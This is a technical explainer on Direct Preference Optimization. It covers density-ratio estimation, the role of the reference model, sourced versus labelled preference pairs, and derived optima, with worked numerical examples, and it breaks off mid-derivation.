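# Reference Models and Rejected Responses: What a Preference-Optimized Policy Represents

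## Preference training as the estimation of a density ratio

Preference optimization is a late stage in the training of many language models. Developers take a model that already writes fluent answers and train it on comparisons, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse response. Older pipelines fit a separate model of what people like, then run reinforcement learning against it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) replaces both steps with a single classification loss on the comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that this loss has the same optimum in theory. Developers still use DPO. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of six open-weight base models, lists a DPO stage in the training of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5.

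DPO trains one model while a second, the reference model, stays fixed. The loss divides the trained model's probabilities by the reference model's. Putting such a ratio inside a classification loss is the standard way to estimate a density ratio, and statisticians have worked out what this kind of loss learns and what it needs from the samples on each side. Those requirements bear directly on the choice of reference model.

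### Policies and preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for a given prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses y. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as π(y|x). Response probabilities are tiny, about 10^−60 for a 200-token response whose tokens each have probability one half, so the formulas below use logarithms.

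A preference pair consists of a chosen response y_w (w for "winning") and a rejected response y_l ("losing") to the same prompt. People who compare responses disagree with each other, so the usual model of their choices is probabilistic. It comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x,y), and the chance that one response beats another depends on the gap between their rewards:

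P(y_1 beats y_2 | x) = σ(r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and DPO depends on this property.

### From a reward to the DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older pipeline, starts with supervised fine-tuning: the developer trains the model to imitate good answers. The resulting model writes pairs of responses, people label them, and a reward model learns r from the labels. The last step looks for the policy that maximizes

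average reward of the policy's responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the policy equals the reference model and grows as the two diverge. The setting β controls how strongly training penalizes this divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

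This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into the task of minimizing the average of log[π/π_ref] − r/β. The reward term can move inside the logarithm, as a factor exp(r/β) next to π_ref. A normalizer Z(x) makes that product sum to one over all responses. What remains is the KL divergence between π and a fixed distribution, minus log Z(x), and the policy has no influence on the second term. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

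π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 25%, and judges prefer A in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The best policy gives A a probability of about 48% with β = 1, 71% with β = 0.5, and 99.99% with β = 0.1. When β is small, a mild preference can therefore outweigh almost any probabilities the reference model assigns.

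Nobody can use the formula directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry gap. That leaves an expression in two language models' probabilities, which a computer can evaluate. Fitting it to the data by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

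L_DPO = −E log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

E is the average over the prompts and pairs in the dataset, and π is the policy being trained. The term β log[π/π_ref] is the implicit reward, which is high for a response that is more likely under the policy than under the reference model. The loss falls as the chosen response's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected one's. In the toy example with β = 1, the log-ratios at the optimum are +0.64 for A and −0.36 for B, and their difference of 1 equals the gap in the judges' rewards. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarization.

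Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and each response in a pair has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. Each step then raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a loss that raises one probability and lowers the other without this weighting, the model's summaries degenerated into one word repeated over and over.

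For each preference pair, the DPO loss needs only two numbers from the reference model, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. It never needs a response that the reference model wrote. Lambert points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that a developer can compute these log-probabilities for the whole dataset once, before training, and halve peak memory by not keeping the reference model loaded.

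### Why a classifier learns a density ratio

A density ratio is the probability of an item under one distribution divided by its probability under another. The name comes from the continuous case, where probability densities replace probabilities. One could estimate both distributions and divide, but *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) explains that the ratio is easier to estimate, because the two densities determine the ratio but cannot be recovered from it.

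A classifier finds it without estimating either density. Take equal numbers of samples from two distributions a and b, shuffle them, and train a classifier to tell where each sample came from. By Bayes' theorem the correct probability that a sample y came from a is

P(from a | y) = a(y) / [a(y) + b(y)]

The odds, this probability divided by its complement, are then a(y)/b(y), which is the density ratio. If a sentence appears 80 times in a million samples from a and 20 times in a million from b, the estimated probability that an occurrence came from a is 80%, so the odds, and therefore the estimated ratio, are 4 to 1. A logistic classifier outputs log-odds, so with enough data and flexibility its output approaches log[a(y)/b(y)]. Unequal sample sizes only add a constant, as the derivation in *NAS-X* (2023) shows. Several other estimators exist, but Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference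 Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, describe logistic regression as the most common choice.

The argument also works for pairs. Show the classifier one sample from a and one from b, in random order, and let it guess which is which. The chance that y_1 is the one from a is

a(y_1)b(y_2) / [a(y_1)b(y_2) + b(y_1)a(y_2)] = σ( log[a(y_1)/b(y_1)] − log[a(y_2)/b(y_2)] )

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with a log density ratio in place of the reward. DPO trains a classifier of this kind, but restricts the score of a response to the form β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

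### Noise-contrastive estimation and its two requirements

A ratio by itself describes one distribution only relative to another. If one of the two is known, though, the ratio gives the other. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, built a method of fitting statistical models on this observation. The statistician has data from an unknown distribution and picks a second distribution, the noise, whose formula is known; a Gaussian will often do. A computer draws artificial samples from the noise, and a classifier learns to separate them from the data. The classifier's log-odds are not a free function. They have the fixed form

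log p_model(y) − log p_noise(y)

and the only adjustable part is the model. The correct log-odds are log p_data(y) − log p_noise(y), so the best classifier is the one whose model equals the data distribution.

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) appealed to statisticians because it works for models whose probabilities do not sum to one. Maximum likelihood fails there, because a model can raise the likelihood of the data without limit by scaling all its values up. In NCE, scaling up also raises the scores of the noise samples, which increases the classifier's loss. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, proved that with unlimited data the optimum is the data distribution, properly scaled, provided the noise has some probability wherever the data do. The method learns nothing about regions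 where no noise sample can fall, because the classifier has no noise there to compare with the data.

Their practical advice begins by requiring noise that is easy to sample and has an explicit formula for its log-density. The first requirement matters because the noise distribution supplies the contrast samples, and the second because its density appears in the classifier's formula. Users of NCE don't need to separate these two roles, because they pick one distribution for both. Martino (2026), in *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling*, still uses a single density "chosen by the user".

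The proof requires the contrast samples to come from the distribution whose density appears in the formula. The classifier learns the ratio of the data density to the density of the samples' actual distribution, and nothing in the training procedure checks that the two distributions of contrast samples, actual and assumed, match.

In preference training, the reference model supplies the density and the dataset supplies the rejected responses, which may come from another model, an older version of the same model, or a person. If β = 1 and the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, matching the DPO score to the best pair classifier gives π = π_w, provided π_l is the reference model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is a special case of a more general formula, in which π_l and π_ref appear separately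 and need not cancel.

Derivations that connect DPO to contrastive learning tend to assume the matched case. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) considers the task of identifying which of several responses to a prompt came from the ideal policy, when the rest came from the pretrained model. The loss for this task reduces to DPO's when there are two responses and the label treats the higher-reward one as certain to have come from the ideal policy. The pretrained model both generates the noise responses and provides the denominator of the density ratio.

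Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, derive the Bradley-Terry loss in another way and make the substitution explicit. Their objective contains a sum over the reference model's responses. To make the sum computable, they replace the reference model with a distribution that puts half its weight on y_w and half on y_l. The pair from the dataset is therefore used in place of samples from the reference model, regardless of who or what wrote it.

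### Labelled pairs and sourced pairs

How much the split matters depends on how the pairs were made. In a labelled pair, both responses come from the same source and a judge picks the better one. For example, a chatbot collects labelled pairs when it shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. In a sourced pair, the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources, and the source determines the label. A language school makes sourced pairs if it files its teacher's translation of each sentence as "good" and a beginner's as "bad" without comparing the two.

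Sourced pairs are easy to produce, and developers use them at scale. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the OLMo 3 models' preference data paired chosen responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a model of the same family with about a fiftieth of the parameters. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) sets out the idea behind this, that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is better than what it could already write.

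A classifier learns different scores from labelled and sourced pairs. In a labelled pair, both responses come from the same source μ, and a judge chooses between them. The chance of drawing the two responses is μ(y_1)μ(y_2) in either order, so μ cancels and the classifier only has to predict the judge's verdict. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the judge, the best score is the judge's reward, whether or not μ was the reference model. In a sourced pair, the preferred response comes from π_w and the rejected one from π_l, with no judge involved, so the classifier has to predict which source each response came from. The best score is then the log of the two sources' density ratio, log[π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x)]. It rises with quality where the better source writes more good answers than the worse one, but also with any habit of phrasing, length or layout that is more common in the better source.

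For labelled pairs, μ cancels only if the policy is flexible enough to fit every comparison at once. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy that has too few parameters. Depending on how often each pair occurs in the data, DPO moves this policy in the right direction, in the wrong direction, or not at all, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. Language models have billions of parameters but far more possible responses, so μ probably never cancels entirely.

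### The DPO paper's advice on the reference

Rafailov and colleagues had labelled pairs in mind. In their outline of the method, the developer draws both responses from π_ref and then collects human labels. They also expected people to reuse public datasets, and their own three experiments follow this procedure to different degrees.

For the sentiment task, they fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews and used it as the reference model. This same model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, and a sentiment classifier judged the resulting pairs. For summarization, they used human preferences other researchers had gathered on samples from a different model with similar training. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations, in which each pair of responses comes from a large model they could not identify.

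"Direct Preference Optimization" uses the fine-tuned model that generated the data as the reference, π_ref, whenever that model is available. Otherwise, it fine-tunes a model on the chosen responses alone and uses the result as π_ref, as it does for the dialogue task with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. The stated reason is that this brings π_ref closer to the model that produced the data, which is unavailable.

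For labelled pairs this is reasonable. The reward does not depend on the reference model in the ideal case, but the policy does. In the toy example, with the same labels and β = 1, a reference model that gave A 50% instead of 25% would lead to a policy that gives A 73% instead of 48%. A reference model far from the source of the data would also keep the policy near responses that no judge compared. Fine-tuning on the winners brings the reference model closer to the source, and the winners are a reasonably good sample of it. A response's share of the winners is its share of the source, times twice its chance of beating a random rival from that source. No response can therefore be more than twice as common among the winners as in the source, though bad responses can almost disappear.

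DPO did well on both tasks with existing preference data. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for reinforcement learning, and in dialogue it was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's chosen responses. These figures are evidence for the training procedure as a whole. It is hard to say how much the choice of reference model contributed, because Rafailov and colleagues did not rerun either task with a different one.

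The advice has a different effect with sourced pairs, because the chosen responses carry no information about the model that wrote the rejected ones. Fine-tuning the reference model on Qwen3 32B's answers moves it toward Qwen3 32B, while the rejected responses still come from Qwen3 0.6B. In NCE, the denominator should be the density of the distribution that produced the contrast samples, which here is Qwen3 0.6B, so the fine-tuned reference model supplies the wrong density.

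## What distribution the trained policy approaches when the reference does not match

DPO training still works with the wrong density in the denominator, but the loss reaches its minimum at a different policy. For sourced pairs, a short formula gives that policy. The formula assumes unlimited data, training until the loss can fall no further, and a policy that can assign any probability to every response. Real training meets none of these conditions, so the formula is a better guide to the direction in which DPO moves a language model than to where the model ends up.

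### The optimum for sourced pairs

Pan and colleagues prove that if the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from π_w and π_l, the DPO loss is lowest at

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each response by the sum over all responses gives probabilities that add up to one. The result is the reference model's distribution with extra weight on responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected.

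The formula follows from the classifier argument for pairs. Fix a prompt, leave x out of the notation, and take two different responses, y_1 and y_2. Because the draws are independent, a pair with y_1 chosen and y_2 rejected turns up with probability π_w(y_1)π_l(y_2), and the reverse pair with probability π_w(y_2)π_l(y_1). As in that argument, the loss is lowest when the difference d between the two DPO scores, s(y_1) − s(y_2) with s(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], equals the log-odds that y_1 is the chosen response:

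d = log[π_w(y_1)/π_l(y_1)] − log[π_w(y_2)/π_l(y_2)]

A single policy must meet this condition for every pair of responses. This is possible because the right-hand side is the same function evaluated at y_1 and at y_2. Setting s(y) equal to log[π_w(y)/π_l(y)] plus a constant meets every condition, and solving for π gives the formula. Pan and colleagues instead differentiate the loss with respect to the probability of each response and check that the derivative is zero at the policy the formula gives. The pair-by-pair argument also shows that no other policy has a lower loss, as long as both sources give every response nonzero probability.

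Multiplying π_w(y_1) by π_l(y_2) assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt. This holds when two models answer the same prompt separately. It fails if the rejected response is made by inserting an error into the chosen one, or if a developer discards pairs whose answers look equally good, because the rejected response then depends on the chosen one. The best value of d for a pair is still the log-odds of seeing one response chosen over the other rather than the reverse. But the value for y_1 and y_2 plus the value for y_2 and y_3 may no longer equal the value for y_1 and y_3. When they differ, no set of scores fits all the pairs, and DPO's solution is a compromise that the formula does not describe.

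Pan and colleagues also show that the policy in the formula minimizes

KL(π ‖ π_w) − KL(π ‖ π_l) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term pulls the policy toward the chosen distribution, the second pushes it away from the rejected one, and the third keeps it close to the reference model with strength β. The first two sum to the negative of the policy's average log[π_w/π_l]. DPO on sourced pairs therefore has the same solution as reinforcement learning with log[π_w/π_l] as the reward, even though no judge assigned that reward.

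In this version, if the rejected responses come from the reference model, the last two terms combine into −(1 − β) · KL(π ‖ π_l). At β = 1 they cancel, leaving only the pull toward π_w, so the policy copies the chosen distribution. At β = 0.1, nine tenths of the push away from π_l remains, and the policy overshoots π_w.

### The mismatch factor

At β = 1 the formula rearranges to

π(y|x) ∝ π_w(y|x) · [π_ref(y|x)/π_l(y|x)]

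The fraction in brackets, the mismatch factor, is a response's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the distribution that the rejected responses came from. If the two distributions are the same, the factor is 1 everywhere and the policy equals π_w. Otherwise the policy gives extra probability to whatever the reference model writes more often than the rejected source does, whether good or bad. Suppose a reference model ends its answers with an offer of further help ten times as often as Qwen3 0.6B does. After training at β = 1 on pairs with chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B, the policy would, other things equal, make such offers more often than Qwen3 32B does.

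This example applies Pan and colleagues' formula to invented numbers, not taken from their paper, to show the size of the effect. Suppose the chosen source gives three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rejected source gives them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The ratios π_w/π_l are then 3, 1 and 0.2.

| Reference model | Its probabilities for A, B, C | Optimal policy at β = 1 | Probability of A at β = 0.1 |
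|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the rejected source | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 99.997% |
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.71, 0.24, 0.05 | 99.998% |
| Fine-tuned on the chosen responses | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.85, 0.14, 0.01 | 99.999% |

The last row assumes that fine-tuning reproduces the chosen distribution exactly. π_w then appears twice, once as the reference model and once in the ratio π_w/π_l, so the policy at β = 1 is proportional to π_w²/π_l. A reference model equal to the rejected source would give the same policy at β = 0.5. For sourced pairs at β = 1, the DPO paper's advice to fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses therefore has the same effect on the optimum as using the rejected source as the reference and halving β.

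That equivalence depends on the starting value of β. If we write the formula with π_l in place of the reference model, the ratio has exponent 1/β. Fine-tuning the reference on the chosen responses raises this exponent by one, whatever β is. At β = 1 the exponent doubles from 1 to 2, but at β = 0.1 it rises only from 10 to 11.

### Why a small β swamps the reference

Pan and colleagues report that β usually lies between 0.03 and 0.1, so the exponent on the ratio lies between 10 and about 33. The reference model's probability has no exponent. In the example, A's ratio of 3 becomes 59,049 at β = 0.1, and A gets nearly all the probability under each of the three reference models. To recover π_w at this β, the reference model would have to give C, the worst response, a probability of about 99.99997%. Matching the reference model to the rejected source reproduces the chosen distribution exactly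 at β = 1, but doesn't come close at the values of β that people use.

With a small β, the policy concentrates on the responses that best distinguish the chosen source from the rejected one, even if the chosen source rarely gives them. In the example, a fourth response, D, might be a fluent fabrication that the stronger model writes once in 1,000 answers and the weaker model once in 10,000, because the weaker model can seldom sustain the style. D's ratio is 10, the highest of the four. With a matching reference, the policy writes D once in 1,000 answers at β = 1, as the stronger model does, but almost 99% of the time at β = 0.1.

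In real text the ratios can be far larger, because every token contributes a factor. If the chosen source gives each of 200 tokens 1.01 times the probability that the rejected source does, the ratio for the whole response is about 7, and its tenth power is about 440 million.

Developers would not use DPO if it regularly produced a model with one answer per prompt. Stopping training long before the optimum probably prevents this. Pan and colleagues, for example, trained for two passes over the data with a learning rate that peaked at 5 × 10^−7. In runs like these, the reference model probably matters more as the policy's starting point than as a term in the formula.

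### Labelled pairs have a different optimum

None of this carries over directly to labelled pairs, where the common source μ of the two responses cancels if the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, restate the optimum for that case, which is the one from the original derivation of DPO:

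π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

This formula contains neither π_w nor π_l, so there is no mismatch factor, and the reference model need not resemble the rejected responses. It only has to be a distribution that the developer is willing to reweight by the reward. The result also requires full support, meaning that every response has some chance of appearing in the data.

The formula for sourced pairs gives a wrong answer if π_w and π_l are measured in labelled data, because the judge's choice makes the two responses in a pair dependent. Each response from the source is either chosen or rejected, so the two distributions always average to μ.

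Take two responses, A and B, which the source writes equally often, and a judge who picks A in 90% of comparisons between them. (This example, too, is an invented illustration.) A quarter of the pairs are A against A, a quarter are B against B, and half are mixed. A's share of the chosen responses is 0.25 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.70, and its share of the rejected ones is 0.30. With a uniform reference and β = 1, three candidate answers come out:

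- Pairwise DPO gives A a probability of 0.90. Pairs of identical responses have a score difference of zero under any policy, so only the mixed pairs count, and there A wins 90% of the time.
- The formula for independent draws gives 0.845, because the ratios are 0.70/0.30 for A and 0.30/0.70 for B.
- Copying the chosen distribution gives 0.70.

DPO converges to the first of these. The middle one changes if the developer deletes the pairs of identical responses, which have no effect on what the policy learns. A's share of the chosen responses then rises to 0.90 and the formula for independent draws gives 0.988, while DPO still gives 0.90.

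How far one can rely on DPO's optimum being independent of the source of the responses depends on the judge. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this invariance fragile because it needs the Bradley-Terry model to hold. For an arbitrary judge, the paper derives a weaker condition on the optimum. The scores must correctly predict each response's average win rate against opponents drawn from the source, but they need not predict each individual comparison. That average changes with the mix of opponents, so the optimum can depend on the source.

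Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each 90% of the time. The ranking is consistent, but under the Bradley-Terry model A would have to beat C about 99% of the time. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, solving Chen and colleagues' condition gives a policy in which A is about 5 times as likely as B if the source produces all three responses equally often. If the source hardly ever produces C, A is 9 times as likely as B, even though the judge's preference between A and B hasn't changed.

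The source of the responses also matters when the policy has too few parameters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that DPO then picks, from the rewards the policy can express relative to its reference model, the one whose predicted choices are closest to the judge's, weighting each comparison by its frequency in the data.

These effects make the labelled-pair result approximate, but they don't turn it into the sourced-pair formula. When the judge is close to Bradley-Terry, there is still little reason to match the reference to the rejected responses.

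### Responses that the data never contain

Both formulas have problems with responses that are missing from the data. For sourced pairs, a response that only the chosen source writes has an infinite ratio, and the loss keeps falling as the policy moves more probability onto it. A response that only the rejected source writes has a ratio of zero, so its probability goes to zero. If neither source writes a response, its ratio is zero divided by zero, and the formula doesn't determine its probability.

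Kim and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also doesn't determine how much probability goes to responses outside the data. Starting from any optimal policy, one can shrink the probabilities of all the responses in the data by a common factor, distribute the freed probability among responses outside the data in any way, and still have an optimal policy. Suppose the data only compare A with B, and the loss is lowest when A is 9 times as likely as B. A policy that gives A, B and an unseen response C the probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.009, 0.001 and 0.99. DPO allows this because its loss is computed only on responses in the dataset. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does not, because the penalty is averaged over the policy's own responses, so a policy that often writes C is penalized for it.

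The outcome for unseen responses depends on how training moves the policy. Pan and colleagues prove that a gradient step leaves the probability of an unseen response unchanged. The probability of a response in the data rises if it wins more often than the current policy predicts and falls if it wins less often. Their concern is that DPO cannot promote good responses that are missing from the data, but the theorem applies equally to bad ones. If a reference model sometimes repeats a sentence forever, and neither source of the pairs does, no pair penalizes the repetition. If the reference model had written the rejected responses, the repetitions would have appeared among them at their usual rate.

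The proof treats the policy as a lookup table, with a separate adjustable log-ratio for each response. Even for a table, the claim is not quite right, because the probabilities must sum to one. Suppose responses A, B and C start with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and a step in favour of A over B adds 0.5 to A's log-score and subtracts 0.5 from B's. After normalization, the probabilities are about 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. C gains probability although it appears in no pair, because B loses more than A gains. Unseen responses in a table do keep their odds relative to each other.

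The theorem describes a neural network much less accurately, because all responses share the same parameters. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as expected, and the probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed. But a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. When they trained on many pairs at once, many chosen responses became less likely.

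Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call such a fall in the probability of chosen responses likelihood displacement, and trace where the probability goes. In their simplest experiment, a model had to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. They fine-tuned three small open models on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair. With "No" chosen over "Never", OLMo-1B's probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most, although no pair in the dataset contained it.

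They explain this geometrically. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing an internal vector that summarizes the text so far with the token's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the internal vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction largely cancels what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning. Tokens whose vectors point in the remaining direction become more likely, and "Yes" can be one of them.

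The same thing happened in a more realistic setting. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Filtering out the pairs whose two responses had very similar internal representations prevented the drop. The drop is a serious problem for both formulas, which predict more refusals when the chosen responses are refusals.

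Other work suggests that chosen responses commonly lose probability, and not only when answers are one token long. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that when Pythia-410M is trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, the chosen and rejected responses can both become less likely even as the gap between them widens, and probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident about. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) likewise finds that when both responses in a pair lose probability, it moves to responses outside the data. According to *C2-DPO* (2025), the loss fixes only a ratio between the two probabilities, so both can shrink toward zero without increasing the loss.

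With finite data, the optimum is even less constrained. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) considers datasets in which each response occurs in only one pair, as is normal for long answers. Each chosen response has then won its only comparison, so the loss is lowest when its score is infinitely far above that of the rejected response. This is true for every β, so β does not keep the optimal policy near the reference model. Some optimal policies give almost no probability to any chosen response and put nearly all of it on text that never appears in the training set.

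### Imitating the chosen responses or tilting the reference

Researchers have interpreted this mathematics differently. Xiao and colleagues describe preference training as imitation and conclude that, at β = 1, the trained policy equals the distribution of chosen responses at the solution. Pan and colleagues' formula instead gives a reference model tilted by a density ratio.

Given independence and the other idealizations, tilting describes the general case for sourced pairs. Imitation is the special case where β = 1 and the rejected responses are drawn from the reference model. A policy could also match π_w at another β, but only with a contrived reference model like the one that writes C 99.99997% of the time.

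For labelled pairs, the imitation picture fails even under the most favourable conditions. In the two-response example, the reference model and the source are both uniform and β = 1, yet the policy gives A 90% while A makes up only 70% of the chosen responses. Xiao and colleagues use the dataset's pair in place of samples from the reference model. This is harmless if the rejected response is an independent draw from the reference, but in a labelled pair the rejected response is whichever one lost the comparison. The tilting picture still holds in a modified form, with exp(r/β) as the tilt instead of a ratio of the two sources.

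Under Pan and colleagues' formula, the optimal policy can be more accurate than the source of the chosen responses. If A in the three-response example is a correct answer and the others are not, the chosen source is right 60% of the time and the optimal policy at β = 0.1 is right almost always. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits DPO, because it would be unreasonable to expect a policy much better than the answers it learns from. That argument fits imitation better than it fits their formula. The chosen source does limit which answers are available, since the formula gives no probability to an answer that only the rejected source writes. The policy also overshoots the chosen source in favour of the fabrication D once D is in the data, so the overshoot can't be counted on as an improvement.

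They also argue, with supporting experiments, that the rejected responses may matter less than the chosen ones. Two rejected distributions that differ only on responses where π_w is small, they point out, can lead to similar ratios and similar policies. This is plausible if both distributions give those responses a fair amount of probability, because the ratio is then low and the policy avoids them in both cases. The argument fails if a rejected distribution gives them even less probability than π_w does. For example, D has a chosen probability of only 0.001, but it dominates the policy because its rejected probability is ten times smaller.

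*Beyond RLHF* (2025) treats learning from labelled pairs as imitation of an ideal language model π* rather than of the winning responses. It assumes that the judge's choices reflect π*, so that the odds of y_1 beating y_2 are [π*(y_1)/π*(y_2)]^γ for some positive constant γ. The paper proposes a loss similar to DPO's but without the reference model in the score, and proves that its solution converges to π* as the data grow. A separate KL penalty can keep the policy near a reference model.

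Under this assumption, DPO's optimum is proportional to π_ref · (π*)^(γ/β). Even when β = γ, the reference model remains as a factor, so the optimum equals π* only if the reference is uniform. Real judges probably do not behave this way. Almost any language model gives a long response a much lower probability than a short one, so a judge of this kind would nearly always pick the shorter answer unless γ were very small.

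## Density-ratio losses and what they assume about the reference

The formula for sourced pairs starts from DPO and derives the policy it trains toward. Several newer methods start by choosing a target, usually the distribution of chosen responses, then express it as a density ratio and estimate that ratio directly. Turning the ratio back into a policy requires some assumption about how the reference model relates to the responses in the data, and the methods differ mainly in this assumption. If it is false, training still runs, but toward a policy other than the target.

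### Measuring the error of an estimated ratio

These methods share one way of scoring an estimated ratio. Take a convex function h, a curve that bends upward everywhere. If the true ratio for some response is u and the estimate is v, the Bregman divergence is the height of the curve at u above the tangent drawn at v:

B_h(u ‖ v) = h(u) − h(v) − h′(v)(u − v)

It is zero when the estimate is right and positive otherwise. Kim and colleagues credit Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2012) with unifying the well-known estimators in this framework, where the estimators differ only in h.

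Nobody knows the true ratio u, so the divergence looks impossible to compute. But suppose u = a(y)/b(y) and the error is averaged over samples from b. The only term that involves both u and v is −u·h′(v), and averaging (a/b)·h′(v) over b is the same as averaging h′(v) over a. Up to a constant, the average error is therefore

average over b of [v·h′(v) − h(v)] − average over a of h′(v)

We can estimate this loss using only samples from the two distributions. With h(v) = (v − 1)²/2, it becomes the least-squares loss, which is half the average of v² over b, minus the average of v over a. With h(v) = v log v − (1 + v) log(1 + v), it becomes the loss of an ordinary logistic classifier, which is the average of log(1 + v) over b plus the average of log(1 + 1/v) over a.

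If a response has probability 0.6 under a and 0.2 under b, it adds 0.1v² − 0.6v to the least-squares loss, a contribution that is lowest at v = 3, the true ratio. The logistic loss is also lowest at 3, but the two losses differ in how much they penalize errors. The least-squares penalty is half the squared error, so a few responses with huge ratios can dominate it.

A pointwise loss scores each response separately, whereas DPO uses only the difference between the two scores in a pair. A pointwise loss usually sets v = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which uses the reference model as b.

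### Rejected responses as stand-ins for the reference model

Xiao and colleagues use this construction in Direct Imitation Learning. The target is the chosen distribution, so a = π_w and b = π_ref, and the least-squares version of the loss is

L = E[ ½ (π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))² − π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ]

The loss has no β to tune. Its squared term should be an average over the reference model's own responses, but the loss uses the rejected responses from the dataset instead. Xiao and colleagues justify this briefly, saying it is "acceptable to use the set of rejected responses" because the aim is to make those responses less likely anyway, and that the choice works well in practice.

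They also mention pooling the chosen and rejected responses as an alternative. For labelled pairs drawn from the reference model, pooling would have been exact, because the two responses together are an ordinary sample from that model, while the rejected ones alone are a sample of its losing answers.

If the rejected responses really come from some other π_l, the loss drives π/π_ref toward π_w/π_l, and the policy toward

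π_ref(y|x) · π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x)

This is the DPO expression at β = 1, except that DPO's optimum is only proportional to it. Multiplying every probability by the same constant does not change a pairwise loss, because the constant cancels within each pair. A pointwise loss instead assigns a definite value to each response, and these values may not sum to one, as a language model's probabilities must.

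Xiao and colleagues present automatic normalization as a strength of their method, since the product of π_ref and π_w/π_ref is π_w, which sums to one. This holds only if the estimated ratio has π_ref in its denominator. If the denominator is π_l instead, the product need not sum to one.

The three-response example shows the effect. The chosen source gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rejected source gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With a uniform reference, the expression above comes to 1, 0.33 and 0.07, a total of 1.4. No policy can have those probabilities. Minimizing the least-squares loss under the constraint that probabilities sum to one gives

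π = (π_ref/π_l) · max(0, π_w − λ·π_ref)

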